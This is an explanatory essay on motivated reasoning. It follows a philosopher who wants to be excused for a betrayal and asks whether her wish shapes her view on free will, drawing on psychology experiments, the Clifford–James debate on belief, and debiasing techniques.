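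One line of research shows how easily the two explanations get confused. Tali Sharot and colleagues reported that when people learn how common various misfortunes are, they revise estimates of their own risk more after good news than after bad. Critics replied that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce this pattern, and later found the same lopsided revision for events that were neither good nor bad.

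One response is to measure people's prior beliefs and control for them. Matteo Colombo, Leandra Bucher and Yoel Inbar did this with scientific hypotheses that people find morally offensive. The offensiveness of a hypothesis biased people's judgments of how well it explained the evidence, even after the researchers controlled for how credible people had found it beforehand. Paying people to be accurate did not remove the bias. This is some evidence that the bias comes from a motive, but it depends on how well the researchers measured prior belief. If a single rating captures only part of what a person believed beforehand, the influence of the unmeasured part can be mistaken for an effect of offensiveness.

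Assigning wishes at random is a stronger response. A coin toss decided which basketball team each student wanted to win, so the two groups cannot have differed systematically in what they already believed about the game. In the shock experiment, each person feared a left tilt on some trials and a right tilt on others, so a general expectation of left tilts could not explain the results.

Engelmann and colleagues also report a more direct check. Half the patterns in the shock experiment were dangerous. If someone starts from that figure and follows Bayes' rule, her estimates of the probability that a pattern is dangerous will vary from trial to trial but should average 50%. The participants' estimates averaged 48.57%. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and weak evidence alone cannot explain it.

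Prior beliefs could still explain some of the bias if participants did not start from 50%. Perhaps they expected nothing to happen on most trials. That would favour "no loss" when they could lose money and "no gain" when they could win it, and the bias went in those directions in both halves of the last experiment. The expectation would also have most influence when the patterns were hard to see. But it doesn't explain why the bias was so much larger for losses. Suppose the effects of the expectation and the wish add up, and each is equally strong in both groups. Their sum is then the 14-point bias for losses, and their difference is the 5-point bias for gains. The expectation would account for 9.5 points and the wish for 4.5. On this rough estimate, wishes do affect what people think they see, but by less than the results for losses suggest.

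Hannah's wish was not randomly assigned. If she finds every compatibilist reply weak, an earlier belief that determinism rules out free will could explain this as well as her guilt could. If she already held that belief before last spring, when she had nothing to excuse, her wish cannot be its original cause.

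## Do wishes shape beliefs about philosophical questions?

Psychologists have studied this most closely for belief in free will. They asked whether people become more confident that humans have free will when they want to blame somebody else. That wish is nearly the opposite of Hannah's, which is to escape blame herself.

### The wish to punish

Many people think it unfair to punish someone for something that was not up to her. So someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer has a motive to believe that the wrongdoer acted freely. Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014), in *Free to punish*, proposed that this motive helps to explain why belief in free will is so common. Miessler (2015), in *Just World Theory, Free Will, and Apathy*, outlines their five studies, in which people reported more belief in free will after considering an immoral act than a neutral one. In the second study, the researchers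 traced this difference to a stronger desire to punish. Belief also rose when they staged a case of cheating, and people became less receptive to scepticism about free will after hearing about real wrongdoing.

Monroe and Ysidron (2021), in *Not so motivated after all*, ran two exact replications and one close replication. They found no evidence that immoral behaviour raises people's belief in free will in general. But people again attributed more free will to a person who behaved immorally than to one who did something neutral. These beliefs are different, since a juror can become surer that a defendant acted freely without changing her mind about whether people in general have free will.

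Monroe and Ysidron also doubt that a desire to punish explains the result about individuals. People expect others to follow norms, so when someone breaks one, they infer that she strongly wanted to. If by "free will" they mean roughly acting on one's own desires, they will call the act freer. In a further experiment, people attributed more free will to someone who broke a norm, whether the breach was good, bad or merely strange. Their explanation doesn't require people's wishes to shape their judgments, and the inference may even be sensible.

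Clark, Winegard and Shariff (2019), in *Motivated free will belief*, replied with 14 new studies of 4,014 people, all supporting the original theory, and with analyses that combined the existing data. The table shows some of their average correlations. The last column converts each into the rough chance that someone who considered the wrongdoing scores higher than someone from the comparison group. With no effect, it would be 50%. (The conversion assumes groups of equal size and bell-shaped scores.)

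| Belief that researchers measured | Correlation | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| This person acted freely, all studies | .25 | 64% |
| This person acted freely, compared with a neutral act | .30 | 67% |
| This person acted freely, compared with another bad act | .05 | 53% |
| People have free will, all studies | .13 | 57% |
| People have free will, with the questions mixed among others | .04 | 52% |

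Clark and colleagues point out that the failed replications used the type of questionnaire in the last row. A few experiments of ordinary size would usually fail to detect an effect that small. This is a fair reply, but it makes the effect less interesting. If mixing in questions on other topics nearly removes it, the story may have changed people's mood for a minute or two without changing their view of free will.

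They have a better answer to the explanation based on norms. In eight studies, the effects appeared even though people rated the behaviour meant to provoke a desire to punish as no greater a breach of norms than the behaviour in the comparison story. Other evidence fits both theories. For example, *Are morally good actions ever free?* (Clark, Shniderman and colleagues, 2018) found that people also see more free will in good acts than in neutral ones, which could come from a wish to give credit or from surprise at unusual behaviour.

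The published version of the reply, *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021), calls the evidence "not dispositive", which seems right. Both sides agree that people see a wrongdoer as having acted more freely. They still dispute whether the desire to punish causes this, and if that desire affects belief in free will in general, the effect is small.

Research on politics gives the theory some further support. *Political differences in free will belief are associated with differences in moralization* reports that conservatives attributed no more free will than liberals did when both groups thought an act equally wrong, and attributed less when they thought the act less wrong than liberals did. So people's answers seem to follow their moral disapproval. But disapproval is not the same as a wish, and belief in free will may also affect moral judgments. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness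 across 44 countries* argues that people who believe in free will hold wrongdoers more responsible and therefore think they deserve punishment.

### When compatibilism is the convenient answer

One experiment comes close to Hannah's question. In *Forget the Folk*, researchers told participants to read an argument that people have either libertarian or compatibilist free will and to assume that it was correct. Some participants then said whether it makes sense to hold people morally responsible in general, while others said whether it makes sense to blame or praise someone. The researchers expected people to find compatibilist free will more adequate when they had somebody to blame or praise. They concluded from this and related studies that people call free will compatible with determinism when they want to uphold moral responsibility.

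If so, a wish to hold people responsible favours compatibilism, and Hannah's wish to be excused could favour incompatibilism in the same way. The claim about Hannah is a guess, though, because nobody in these experiments had a betrayal of their own to excuse. The comparison also changed more than the wish to blame, since a question about blaming someone is more concrete than one about responsibility in general. People may judge concrete cases differently even if they have no stake in the answer.

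### Does philosophical training help?

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that rationalization probably pervades professional philosophy too, even though philosophers know the standard mistakes and spend years on a question, compared with minutes for the people in these experiments. Training helps a person spot weak arguments, but it also helps her find arguments for whatever she already favours. An ethicist who wants to steal a library book, for example, could construct a plausible excuse from half a dozen moral theories. Keith Stanovich and colleagues found in a review that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence. On several of Dan Kahan's measures, people who reason more deliberately show more motivated reasoning.

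An experiment by Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner shows why rationalization is hard to notice. Participants evaluated fictional college applicants, some with good test scores and mediocre school grades and others with the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to rate applicants lower if they were Black. They also tended to say that test scores mattered more than grades when a Black applicant had mediocre test scores, and that grades mattered more when the grades were mediocre. Either principle is defensible by itself, so the bias is visible only when someone compares the answers across applicants.

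Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest diagnosing rationalization by asking whether the person would have kept her belief without the justification she gives, and whether that justification would have satisfied her if she had had no preference about the answer. If a colleague refutes one of Hannah's premises and she finds a new argument for the same conclusion within a minute, that is a sign that she is rationalizing, but not proof. Even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds a good argument, and a person may have sound reasons that she expresses badly the first time.

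Hannah may not be able to answer the second question by looking inward. People generally think themselves less biased than others, and the processes that bias them are mostly unconscious. Someone who searches her reasoning for bias and finds none may only become more confident.

None of this shows how often philosophers rationalize. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the moral opinions of ethicists, other philosophers and other professors with their behaviour, some of it self-reported. The match was low to moderate in all three groups. Schwitzgebel and Ellis take this to mean that the groups rationalize at about the same rate, but a loose match could have many causes.

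They also cite Immanuel Kant, who argued that the law does not protect illegitimate infants from being killed because they were born outside the law. Prejudice may well explain this argument, though they admit that this is speculation. As a contrasting example, they mention philosophers whom Peter Singer persuaded that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, a conclusion that presumably few of them had wanted to be true.

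### The order of the cases

Most of the experimental evidence on philosophers' judgments comes from Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman. They gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers, then asked them to accept or reject general moral principles.

Such an experiment can test, for example, whether the order in which people read two familiar dilemmas affects their verdicts. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 63% said one ought to divert the trolley, but only 22% said one ought to push the man. There is an order effect if someone who has just condemned the push judges the diversion more harshly than she would have if she had read about it first.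 The facts of the diversion are the same either way, so the order must partly explain at least one of those two verdicts.

According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, the philosophers were as prone as the other groups to order effects and to framing effects, in which the description of a case changes the verdict. They were also at least as likely to go on to endorse principles that fitted the verdicts the experimenters had influenced. A philosopher might sincerely cite such a principle as the reason for her verdict, when the order of the questions had helped produce both.

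This is good evidence that philosophers' judgments of such cases are unstable, but it is little evidence about the effect of wishes, because the order of two dilemmas gives nobody a reason to hope that one answer is correct. At most, a philosopher might want her second answer to be consistent with her first, and that wish would favour whichever answer fits the case she saw first. The results do support Schwitzgebel and Ellis on rationalization, because their definition covers any influence that is poor evidence for the conclusion. It also covers their example of a student who rejects Kant's arguments because he hates Kant's prose.

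### Unhappy philosophers and free will

Philosophers disagree enough that wishes could influence their views. In the 2020 survey, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. On moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, the figures were 62% and 26%. None of the three main theories of ethics had more than 37% support. These divisions don't show that wishes do influence philosophers' views, because philosophers, like Anna and Ben, may have started from different beliefs.

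In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson looked for connections between philosophers' views and their psychology. They emailed 3,683 people and advertised the survey online. The final sample was 314 philosophers, most of them professors, who answered thirty philosophical questions and a long list of questions about themselves. With so many comparisons, some correlations would look strong by chance, so Yaden and Anderson applied a strict correction, which the correlations below passed.

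| View | Trait or experience | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| There is no free will | Satisfaction with life | −.24 |
| There is no free will | Symptoms of anxiety and depression | .21 |
| God exists | A life-changing religious experience | .63 |
| God exists | Right-leaning politics | .32 |
| Only consequences make acts right or wrong | Interest in numbers | .22 |
| There are objective moral facts | Use of psychedelic drugs | −.21 |

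The correlation between life satisfaction and disbelief in free will was −.24. The two share about 6% of their variation, so a philosopher's life satisfaction is a poor guide to whether she believes in free will. For comparison, Yaden and Anderson give .23 as the correlation between alcohol and aggressive behaviour. Personality, age, gender and income had no reliable connection with any of the philosophical views.

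The link between unhappiness and disbelief in free will could have several explanations. A depressed person may feel that nothing she does makes a difference, which could make free will seem like an illusion. Or she may have become depressed because she stopped believing in it. The philosopher and psychologist William James thought that choosing to believe in free will had helped him out of a long depression. Something else, such as a serious illness, could also cause both. Only about 42 of the 314 philosophers in the survey denied free will. Each philosopher was surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the unhappiness or the disbelief came first.

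The survey also had no question about what participants hoped was true. Someone unhappy with her life might want to believe that she could not have lived it differently, or that she is free to change it. If the correlation had gone the other way, it would have been just as easy to think of a wish that explained it.

The correlation for theism is much larger, but part of it comes from the question itself, because a person who believes in God is more likely to describe an overwhelming experience as religious. Many believers would also say that such an experience was their evidence, in which case the experience could explain the belief without any wish.

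### Hoping that God exists, and hoping not

In *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, Draper and Nichols (2013) describe the field as too partisan, too polemical, too narrow in the positions it considers and too ready to judge arguments by religious standards. For example, a believer could consistently say that terrible suffering is strong evidence against God but that other evidence outweighs it, yet Draper and Nichols say that almost none do.

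Draper and Nichols blame emotion and group loyalty, working mostly outside awareness. They argue that a religious philosopher at a religious college who stops believing in God might lose her job and endanger her marriage, while a metaphysician who stops believing that objects are extended in time as well as in space faces neither risk. They also cite experiments in which Geoffrey Cohen told liberals that the Democratic party favoured a harsh welfare policy, and told conservatives that the Republican party favoured a generous one. Participants sided with their party but believed that the content of the policy had persuaded them.

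Draper and Nichols's most telling example concerns the defence of theism that Wykstra made famous. Some philosophers say that we cannot tell whether God would prevent terrible suffering, but remain confident that God would create order, intelligence or sacred texts. Draper and Nichols think that these philosophers are mostly unaware of the tension, and that they apply scepticism only where it protects their belief. Draper and Nichols assume that colleagues will recognise the faults they list, rather than trying to prove that the field has them. They also say that they lack the data to judge whether non-religious philosophers of religion do any better.

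A defender of the field could reply that selection explains much of the pattern. Suppose, using invented figures, 200 of 1,000 young philosophers believe in God, and 15% of the believers but only 1% of the others specialise in philosophy of religion. The field then gains 30 believers and 8 others, so 79% of its new members are believers, even though nobody has changed their mind or judged an argument unfairly. Selection could also explain why philosophers of religion write mostly about the religions they grew up with, and why editors can guess which side a contributor will take.

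Selection explains double standards less well. A believer who enters the field with her mind made up can still be equally sceptical about what God would create and what God would prevent. Selection and bias could also work together, because the people who choose the subject for religious reasons may have the most to lose from changing their minds.

Atheists can have wishes about God too. In *The Last Word* (1997), the philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, admits that he hopes there is no God, and he suspects that the feeling is not rare. His admission is good evidence of what he wanted, but it doesn't show that the wish made him an atheist or kept him one. Nor can you work out what a philosopher wants from what she concludes, since other atheists may wish they could believe in an afterlife, and some believers may wish they could stop believing in hell.

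### The missing studies

In the experiments on punishment, researchers tried to change what people wanted, but they did not test what philosophers conclude after long reflection. The research on philosophers measured their views, their traits or the effect of question order. A study of whether wishes shape philosophical conclusions would have to measure or change what philosophers want and then follow what they come to believe.

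Researchers could ask new graduate students how probable they think compatibilism is and how much they want it to be true, then ask again five years later. Suppose that, among students who gave the same first estimate, those who had wanted it more now thought it more probable than the others did. That would be some evidence that their wishes had influenced their beliefs. It would not be conclusive, since a student may hope for an answer partly because she already senses, without being able to say why, that the arguments favour it.

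A stronger design would assign people a stake at random. Students could read the same arguments and then debate an assigned side for a prize. Half would learn their side before reading and half afterwards, and all would give a private estimate before the debate. If opinions leaned towards the assigned side only among those who knew it while reading, the stake must have affected how they read. A prize is a much weaker motive than guilt or faith, though, and even this result would leave some doubt, because the students, like the people playing plaintiffs and defendants, might simply have concentrated on the arguments they would need.

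Established philosophers would be harder to study in this way because they seem to change their minds so seldom. Among people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, overall support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points. Individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but a researcher who wants to see how a wish affects belief would do better to start with people who have not yet made up their minds.

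## Does a wish behind a belief count against the belief?

Even if a psychologist proved that Hannah accepts incompatibilism only because she wants to be excused, incompatibilism could still be true. Inferring that a belief is false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

The discovery does affect how much Hannah's conviction is worth as evidence. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, May retells a story from the actor Matthew McConaughey, who read a script when the offer was $5 million and again when it reached $14.5 million. The script seemed funnier and more dramatic the second time, though every word was the same. It may have been excellent, but his new opinion doesn't show that, because the money would probably have improved his opinion of a bad script too.

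The same reasoning applies when a colleague hears that Hannah has become convinced of incompatibilism. He starts from a probability of 0.5 and hasn't looked at her arguments. The figures in the table are invented. In the middle row, he thinks there is a 30% chance that her wish determined her conclusion, so he averages the other two rows.

| Influence of Hannah's wish | Chance she is convinced if incompatibilism is true | Chance she is convinced if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Colleague's new probability |
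|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| May have decided the matter | 69% | 41% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| Decided the matter | 90% | 90% | 1 | 0.50 |

Learning about the wish removes some or all of the support that her conviction gave, but it never lowers his probability for incompatibilism below 0.5. It would do so only if she were easier to convince when incompatibilism is false than when it is true. If he had thought incompatibilism unlikely from the start, he would go back to thinking it unlikely, but not because of her wish.

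He can also examine her arguments, which are as good or bad as they would be coming from a stranger. And a wish is rarely the only influence on a belief. In the toy-car races, most students picked the car that looked faster even when they wanted the other one to win, so their predictions were still good evidence of which car looked faster.

### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Carter and McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* that someone who reaches a true belief through motivated reasoning may not be justified in holding it, even if she has excellent evidence. In one of their examples, Rae irrationally trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores three pieces of evidence in an Italian's work, then accepts the same three in a Frenchman's. Philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from properly basing the belief on them. Rae has good reasons and relies on them, but only because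 the author is French.

Carter and McKenna think many people resemble Rae. In their example, a student named Tim accepts climate science because everyone around him approves of it, and he would have rejected it just as readily in a different household. One could object that Tim is sensibly deferring to experts, but Carter and McKenna reply that it matters why he defers. An expert's knowledge is a good reason to trust her about the climate, but the fact that she shares his values is not.

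They support this with a survey by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which 78% of Americans on the political left thought most scientists agree that global temperatures are rising, compared with 19% on the right. But only 20% on the left thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely, compared with 37% on the right. The US National Academy of Sciences had reported a consensus on both points. If people on the left were following their group, this led them towards the experts on global temperatures but away from them on nuclear waste.

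Carter and McKenna say that their conclusion holds whether or not motivated reasoning is reliable. But they fault Rae partly because trusting authors by nationality is generally unreliable. If some wish led people to the truth in most ordinary situations, that reason would not apply. Their case is stronger against people like Tim, who reached the truth through a habit that often misleads.

Their last example, Diane, accepts climate science because the evidence seems good to her. Then she reads the research on motivated reasoning and can no longer rule out that she is like Tim. On some theories of knowledge, this doubt alone could remove her justification, even if she had reasoned well. The middle row of the table suggests that a possible bias is a reason for her to lower her confidence, but not to ignore her own judgment completely.

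### Wishes that affect what people see

Siegel's *How is wishful seeing like wishful thinking?* asks whether a wish can spoil an experience in the way it can spoil a belief. In one example, Jill's wish for Jack to be happy makes his neutral face look happy to her. From her point of view, it is reasonable to believe her eyes. Yet it seems odd that an experience produced by her own wish could give her evidence that he is happy.

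Siegel thinks that such an experience supports a belief less than an ordinary one does, but defends only a first step in the paper, that wishes can influence experiences in the same ways they influence beliefs. The likelihood ratio supports the same conclusion. If Jack would have looked happy to Jill however he felt, she learns almost nothing by looking, even if nobody could blame her for trusting what she saw. Hannah may be in the same position when an argument looks sound to her, and examining it more closely may not help.

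In another version, Jill notices Jack's bouncy step but misses his furrowed brow and slumped shoulders. Everything she notices is real, but she is misled because she overlooks the rest. Hannah could make this mistake by reading only arguments for incompatibilism, even if they were all good.

Siegel also points out that a wish can cause a belief without counting against it. Someone who hopes a hypothesis is true may investigate it for that reason and find strong evidence. Or she may first believe it out of hope and later rely on evidence instead. "You only believe that because you wanted to" could then accurately describe how she began without being an objection to her current belief.

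### Can bias lead towards the truth?

Puddifoot argues in *Bias doesn't always undermine truth* that motivated reasoning doesn't always lead people away from the truth. In her example, a young woman wants to become a leading research scientist and wants to believe that she is as likely to succeed as anyone else. She has read a lot about the barriers women face in science but focuses on the successes of particular well-known women.

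This could bring her closer to the truth if, for instance, what she had read exaggerated the barriers. But she would have focused on the same successes if it had been accurate, so her optimism is no evidence that it exaggerated them or that her bias corrected an error.

Wishes are more useful for getting people to investigate. James says in *The Will to Believe* that a person with no interest in the results makes a hopeless investigator, and that the best investigator is eager for one side to win but just as nervous about being deceived. A group might achieve a similar balance if its members want different answers. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of a talk by Cameron Martel, political motivation may be what gets members of the public to produce many good fact-checks. May likewise thinks that a marketplace of motivated reasoners can make intellectual progress, provided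 they admit their biases and want the truth. Such progress depends on somebody wanting to find the mistakes, which is less likely if nearly everyone hopes for the same answer.

### Clifford and the shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician William Clifford makes the classic case against believing what one wishes. He imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship. The owner suspects that the ship needs expensive repairs. He tells himself that it has survived many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board, until he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

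Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford is judging how the man got his belief and allows that the belief might have been true, so he does not commit the genetic fallacy.

Clifford concludes from such cases that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralized version of evidentialism, the view that evidence alone should settle what we believe. Clifford's main reason is that no belief is entirely private. Accepting even a harmless belief carelessly makes a person more credulous, which gives her neighbours less reason to be careful about what they tell her. He also thinks that someone who wants a belief to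 be true cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt.

Clifford accepts that people often have to act before the evidence is in, but says they can act on probabilities without believing. Hannah can apologise to her friend without first deciding whether she was to blame.

### James's reply

James replies that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that Clifford puts avoiding errors first. Someone who never believes anything avoids every error but also misses every truth. Evidence cannot settle how to balance the two aims, and James thinks Clifford's choice expresses a fear of being fooled. He asks what proof there is that "dupery through hope is so much worse than dupery through fear".

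James says that our "passional nature", which includes our hopes, fears and loyalties, may decide between two beliefs only if evidence cannot settle the matter and the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both beliefs seem like real possibilities to the person choosing. It is forced if they cannot avoid choosing. Whether to take an umbrella is not a forced choice, because they can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high, the opportunity is unique and they cannot reverse the decision later, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

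Few unresolved philosophical questions meet all these conditions. James says that most people lose nothing by having no opinion on whether conscious states cause anything, so they should keep weighing the reasons. The same seems true of physicalism and of whether time could pass without change.

James thinks religion does qualify for anyone who finds it a live possibility. If it is true, he says, believers gain something important even now, and a person who waits for proof loses it as surely as one who disbelieves. He compares the person who waits to a man who never proposes to a woman because he isn't certain she will prove an angel. But this assumes that the benefit depends on belief. If someone could get it by living religiously while remaining unsure, the choice would not be forced. James replies in part that the evidence may be available only to people who first show some willingness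 to believe.

He thinks moral questions also qualify, because we can't learn from science what is worth wanting. His argument is more convincing for the question of whether to care about morality at all than for moral realism, since a person can keep her promises while undecided about whether there are objective moral facts.

Free will is a harder case. Hannah's choice is live but not momentous, because she can change her mind about compatibilism next year. It isn't forced either, if all she needs to know is how to treat her friend. James's situation was different when he chose to believe in free will during his depression. If nothing else could help him, he would have lost as much by waiting as by disbelieving. But the belief that helped him was that he was free, and he could have held it without deciding whether freedom is compatible with determinism.

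The requirement that evidence cannot settle the question is also risky to apply, because people can be wrong about which questions are unanswerable. Comte was sure that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of, but astronomers later found out. A person who lets her hopes decide because a question seems unanswerable may stop looking for evidence too soon.

Even where James is right that people may hold a belief, that permission doesn't make the belief more probable. He does describe exceptions in which faith helps to create the fact. For example, someone who assumes a new acquaintance likes him may behave so warmly that she comes to like him. Compatibilism isn't one of these exceptions, because believing it can't help make it true.

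### People who know that they are biased

People sometimes recognize their own biased reasoning and condone it, according to Cusimano and Lombrozo's *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (2023). Psychologists have often assumed instead that people disapprove of biased reasoning and therefore have to hide their own bias from themselves. Cusimano and Lombrozo asked 347 adults about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". When participants thought their evidence favoured a claim, they believed it 90% of the time. When they thought it didn't, they believed it 17% of the time, or 43% for the fifth of beliefs they considered most morally valuable. They generally felt justified in these beliefs too.

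Some of these participants may simply have been following James's advice, because the researchers counted evenly balanced evidence as not favouring a claim.

In another experiment, 700 people read about one of two similar studies of restaurant tipping. One found that Black customers tipped less than white customers on average, and the other found no difference. Only 53% accepted the first result, while 70% accepted the second, even though participants' earlier guesses had leaned slightly towards a difference. Those who rejected the first result said that concern about being disrespectful had affected them about as much as it affected other participants, although people usually see more bias in others than in themselves. In a similar experiment, 74% said that this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

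People were less willing to admit to ordinary wishful thinking, which they attributed more to others than to themselves. So Hannah might readily say that she rejects compatibilism because blaming people is cruel, but not that she rejects it because she feels guilty.

Jettinghoff (2025), in *Believe What You Will*, asked people what factual beliefs should depend on and sorted the respondents into three groups. Empiricists mostly approved of accuracy alone. Moralists also approved of moral considerations, and "indiscriminates" approved of those plus emotional and, to a lesser extent, social ones. In a sample matched to the US population on sex, education and party, 20% were empiricists, 49% moralists and 31% indiscriminates. These shares varied widely between samples, and empiricists made up between 10% and 35%.

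Jettinghoff then gave about 2,500 people a test of emotional or analytic intelligence and told them, falsely, that they had scored well above or well below their own prediction. People who got bad news tended to lower their opinion of the skill's usefulness, compared with people who got good news. In both experiments, only the indiscriminates reliably showed this bias, which suggests that people's principles make some difference to how they reason. But the average effect was only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and the difference between indiscriminates and moralists was not statistically reliable in the second experiment. In later experiments, even empiricists were more willing to count an anecdote as evidence when they had a moral motive to do so.

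Telling someone that a wish biased her belief may therefore achieve little if she already knows this and approves. She needs a reason to think the wish shouldn't have influenced her, which is what Clifford and James disagree about.

### Distrusting an answer because it is welcome

A person who has learned about wishful thinking may make the opposite mistake and treat unwelcome answers as more likely to be true. James complained of writers who seemed to think that an honest mind should prefer what is bitter. Hannah hopes that incompatibilism is true, while the judge who has spent thirty years sending people to prison dreads it. If being unwelcome made an answer more likely to be true, the same arguments should make Hannah doubt incompatibilism and the judge accept it.

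Correcting for a wish means removing only the wish's effect. Suppose Hannah's reading has raised her probability for incompatibilism from 0.5 to 0.75, which is odds of 3:1. If she decides that her wish probably doubled the apparent strength of the evidence, she should halve the odds to 1.5:1, a probability of 0.6. She would have a reason to go below 0.5 only if she thought her wish had more than tripled that apparent strength.

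A better argument for being suspicious of comforting claims is that people probably repeat them on weaker evidence. The fact that many people believe such a claim may therefore be weaker evidence that it is true, but that doesn't make their agreement evidence against it.

It can also be informative when someone accepts an answer she hoped to reject. If the judge becomes an incompatibilist despite her dread, her conviction is probably better evidence than Hannah's, because she resisted the conclusion and so is less likely to have been convinced by a bad argument. But someone who prides herself on facing hard truths may want the bleak answer, and then her conviction should be discounted as much as Hannah's.

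## How can you check your own reasoning for these errors?

Hannah could ask herself whether guilt has affected her judgment of the argument against compatibilism. She would probably answer no, but her answer would be very weak evidence that it hasn't, because people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot.

### The bias blind spot

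In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Students at a selective university might be right to think that they reason better than most people, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students also rated themselves as less biased, but by a smaller margin (5.05 against 5.85). But they thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are hard to miss in oneself.

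In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people do this. Only 19 of the 79 said that objective measures would be less favourable than their own ratings. If the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about half could have been better than average, so about 34 of the 79 had rated themselves too highly.

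The third experiment used a bogus test of social intelligence. Students took it in pairs, and the researchers decided at random which of the two would get a high score. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. On a seven-point scale, people in these pairs rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion at 4.30 on average and its influence on their own at 3.57. Nearly all of this gap came from the high scorers, since the low scorers rated the influence on themselves and on their partners about equally.

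Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the first two kinds of test with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They found a large blind spot, about one standard deviation. Unlike the Stanford students, their participants also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings than other people, so part of the blind spot may be plain self-flattery. The blind spot was slightly larger in people who believed more strongly in their own free will.

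Pronin and Kugler propose another cause in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). When people judge whether they themselves are biased, they rely more on introspection than on how they have behaved, but they don't do this when they judge others. Hannah can look through her thoughts and find only thoughts about the argument, because a wish can make a premise look plausible without her noticing.

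Admitting to bias doesn't seem to make people less biased either. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of the people who assess national risks for one European country, along with a group of master's students. Both groups had a blind spot, but the size of a person's blind spot was unrelated to their confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already thinks.

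General training about biases helps a little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average benefit was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a trained student would do better than an untrained one about 57% of the time. None of the trials had a clearly low risk of methodological bias, and it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom. The risk analysts also showed less confirmation bias after 40 minutes of training, but everyone in that experiment had the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice.

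Hannah therefore needs checks that don't depend on how fair she feels.

### Estimate your chances before you search

A failed search is evidence that there is no answer only to the extent that the search would probably have found one. Before she starts searching, Hannah should write down s, her chance of finding an answer if there is one. If she waits until she has failed, she may set s too high, because a high s would make her failure strong evidence against compatibilism, which is the result she wants.

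The evidence for this check comes from other kinds of judgment. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment in which people who committed to hiring criteria in advance no longer showed gender bias. In another experiment, people explained beforehand how a scientific finding might hold up in new data and how it might fail to. This reduced hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the outcome all along.

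Writing down a guess stops Hannah from adjusting it later, but doesn't make it accurate. She could get a better estimate by practising on old arguments that philosophers now agree are mistaken, like the fatalist's. Suppose she takes ten she has never studied, spends an evening on each and finds the mistake in two. Then 0.2 is a reasonable first estimate of s. It is probably too high for free will, because mistakes that everyone now recognises are likely to be easier to find than a solution people still dispute. She would also learn how often she is satisfied with a bad reply, which would help her estimate f, her chance of seeming to find an answer when there is none.

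She should not use a figure from a subject she knows better. Weather forecasters get constant feedback and are very accurate about the chance of rain, but Axt and To mention a study in which forecasters were more overconfident than university students about general knowledge.

### Argue the other side

*Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith, 2024) describes a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found the study that supported its own view more convincing.

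Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment*, tested a remedy in two experiments with 150 people. In one, people judged new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of somebody's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as they could. This makes sense if most people believe they are already being fair, since only the instruction to consider the opposite would then give them something new to do.

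Other experiments have mostly had similar results. According to Axt and To, people became less overconfident about trivia answers after listing reasons the answers might be wrong. In another study, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, then guessed again as someone who disagreed with them would. The average of their two guesses was more accurate than the average for people who imagined someone who agreed.

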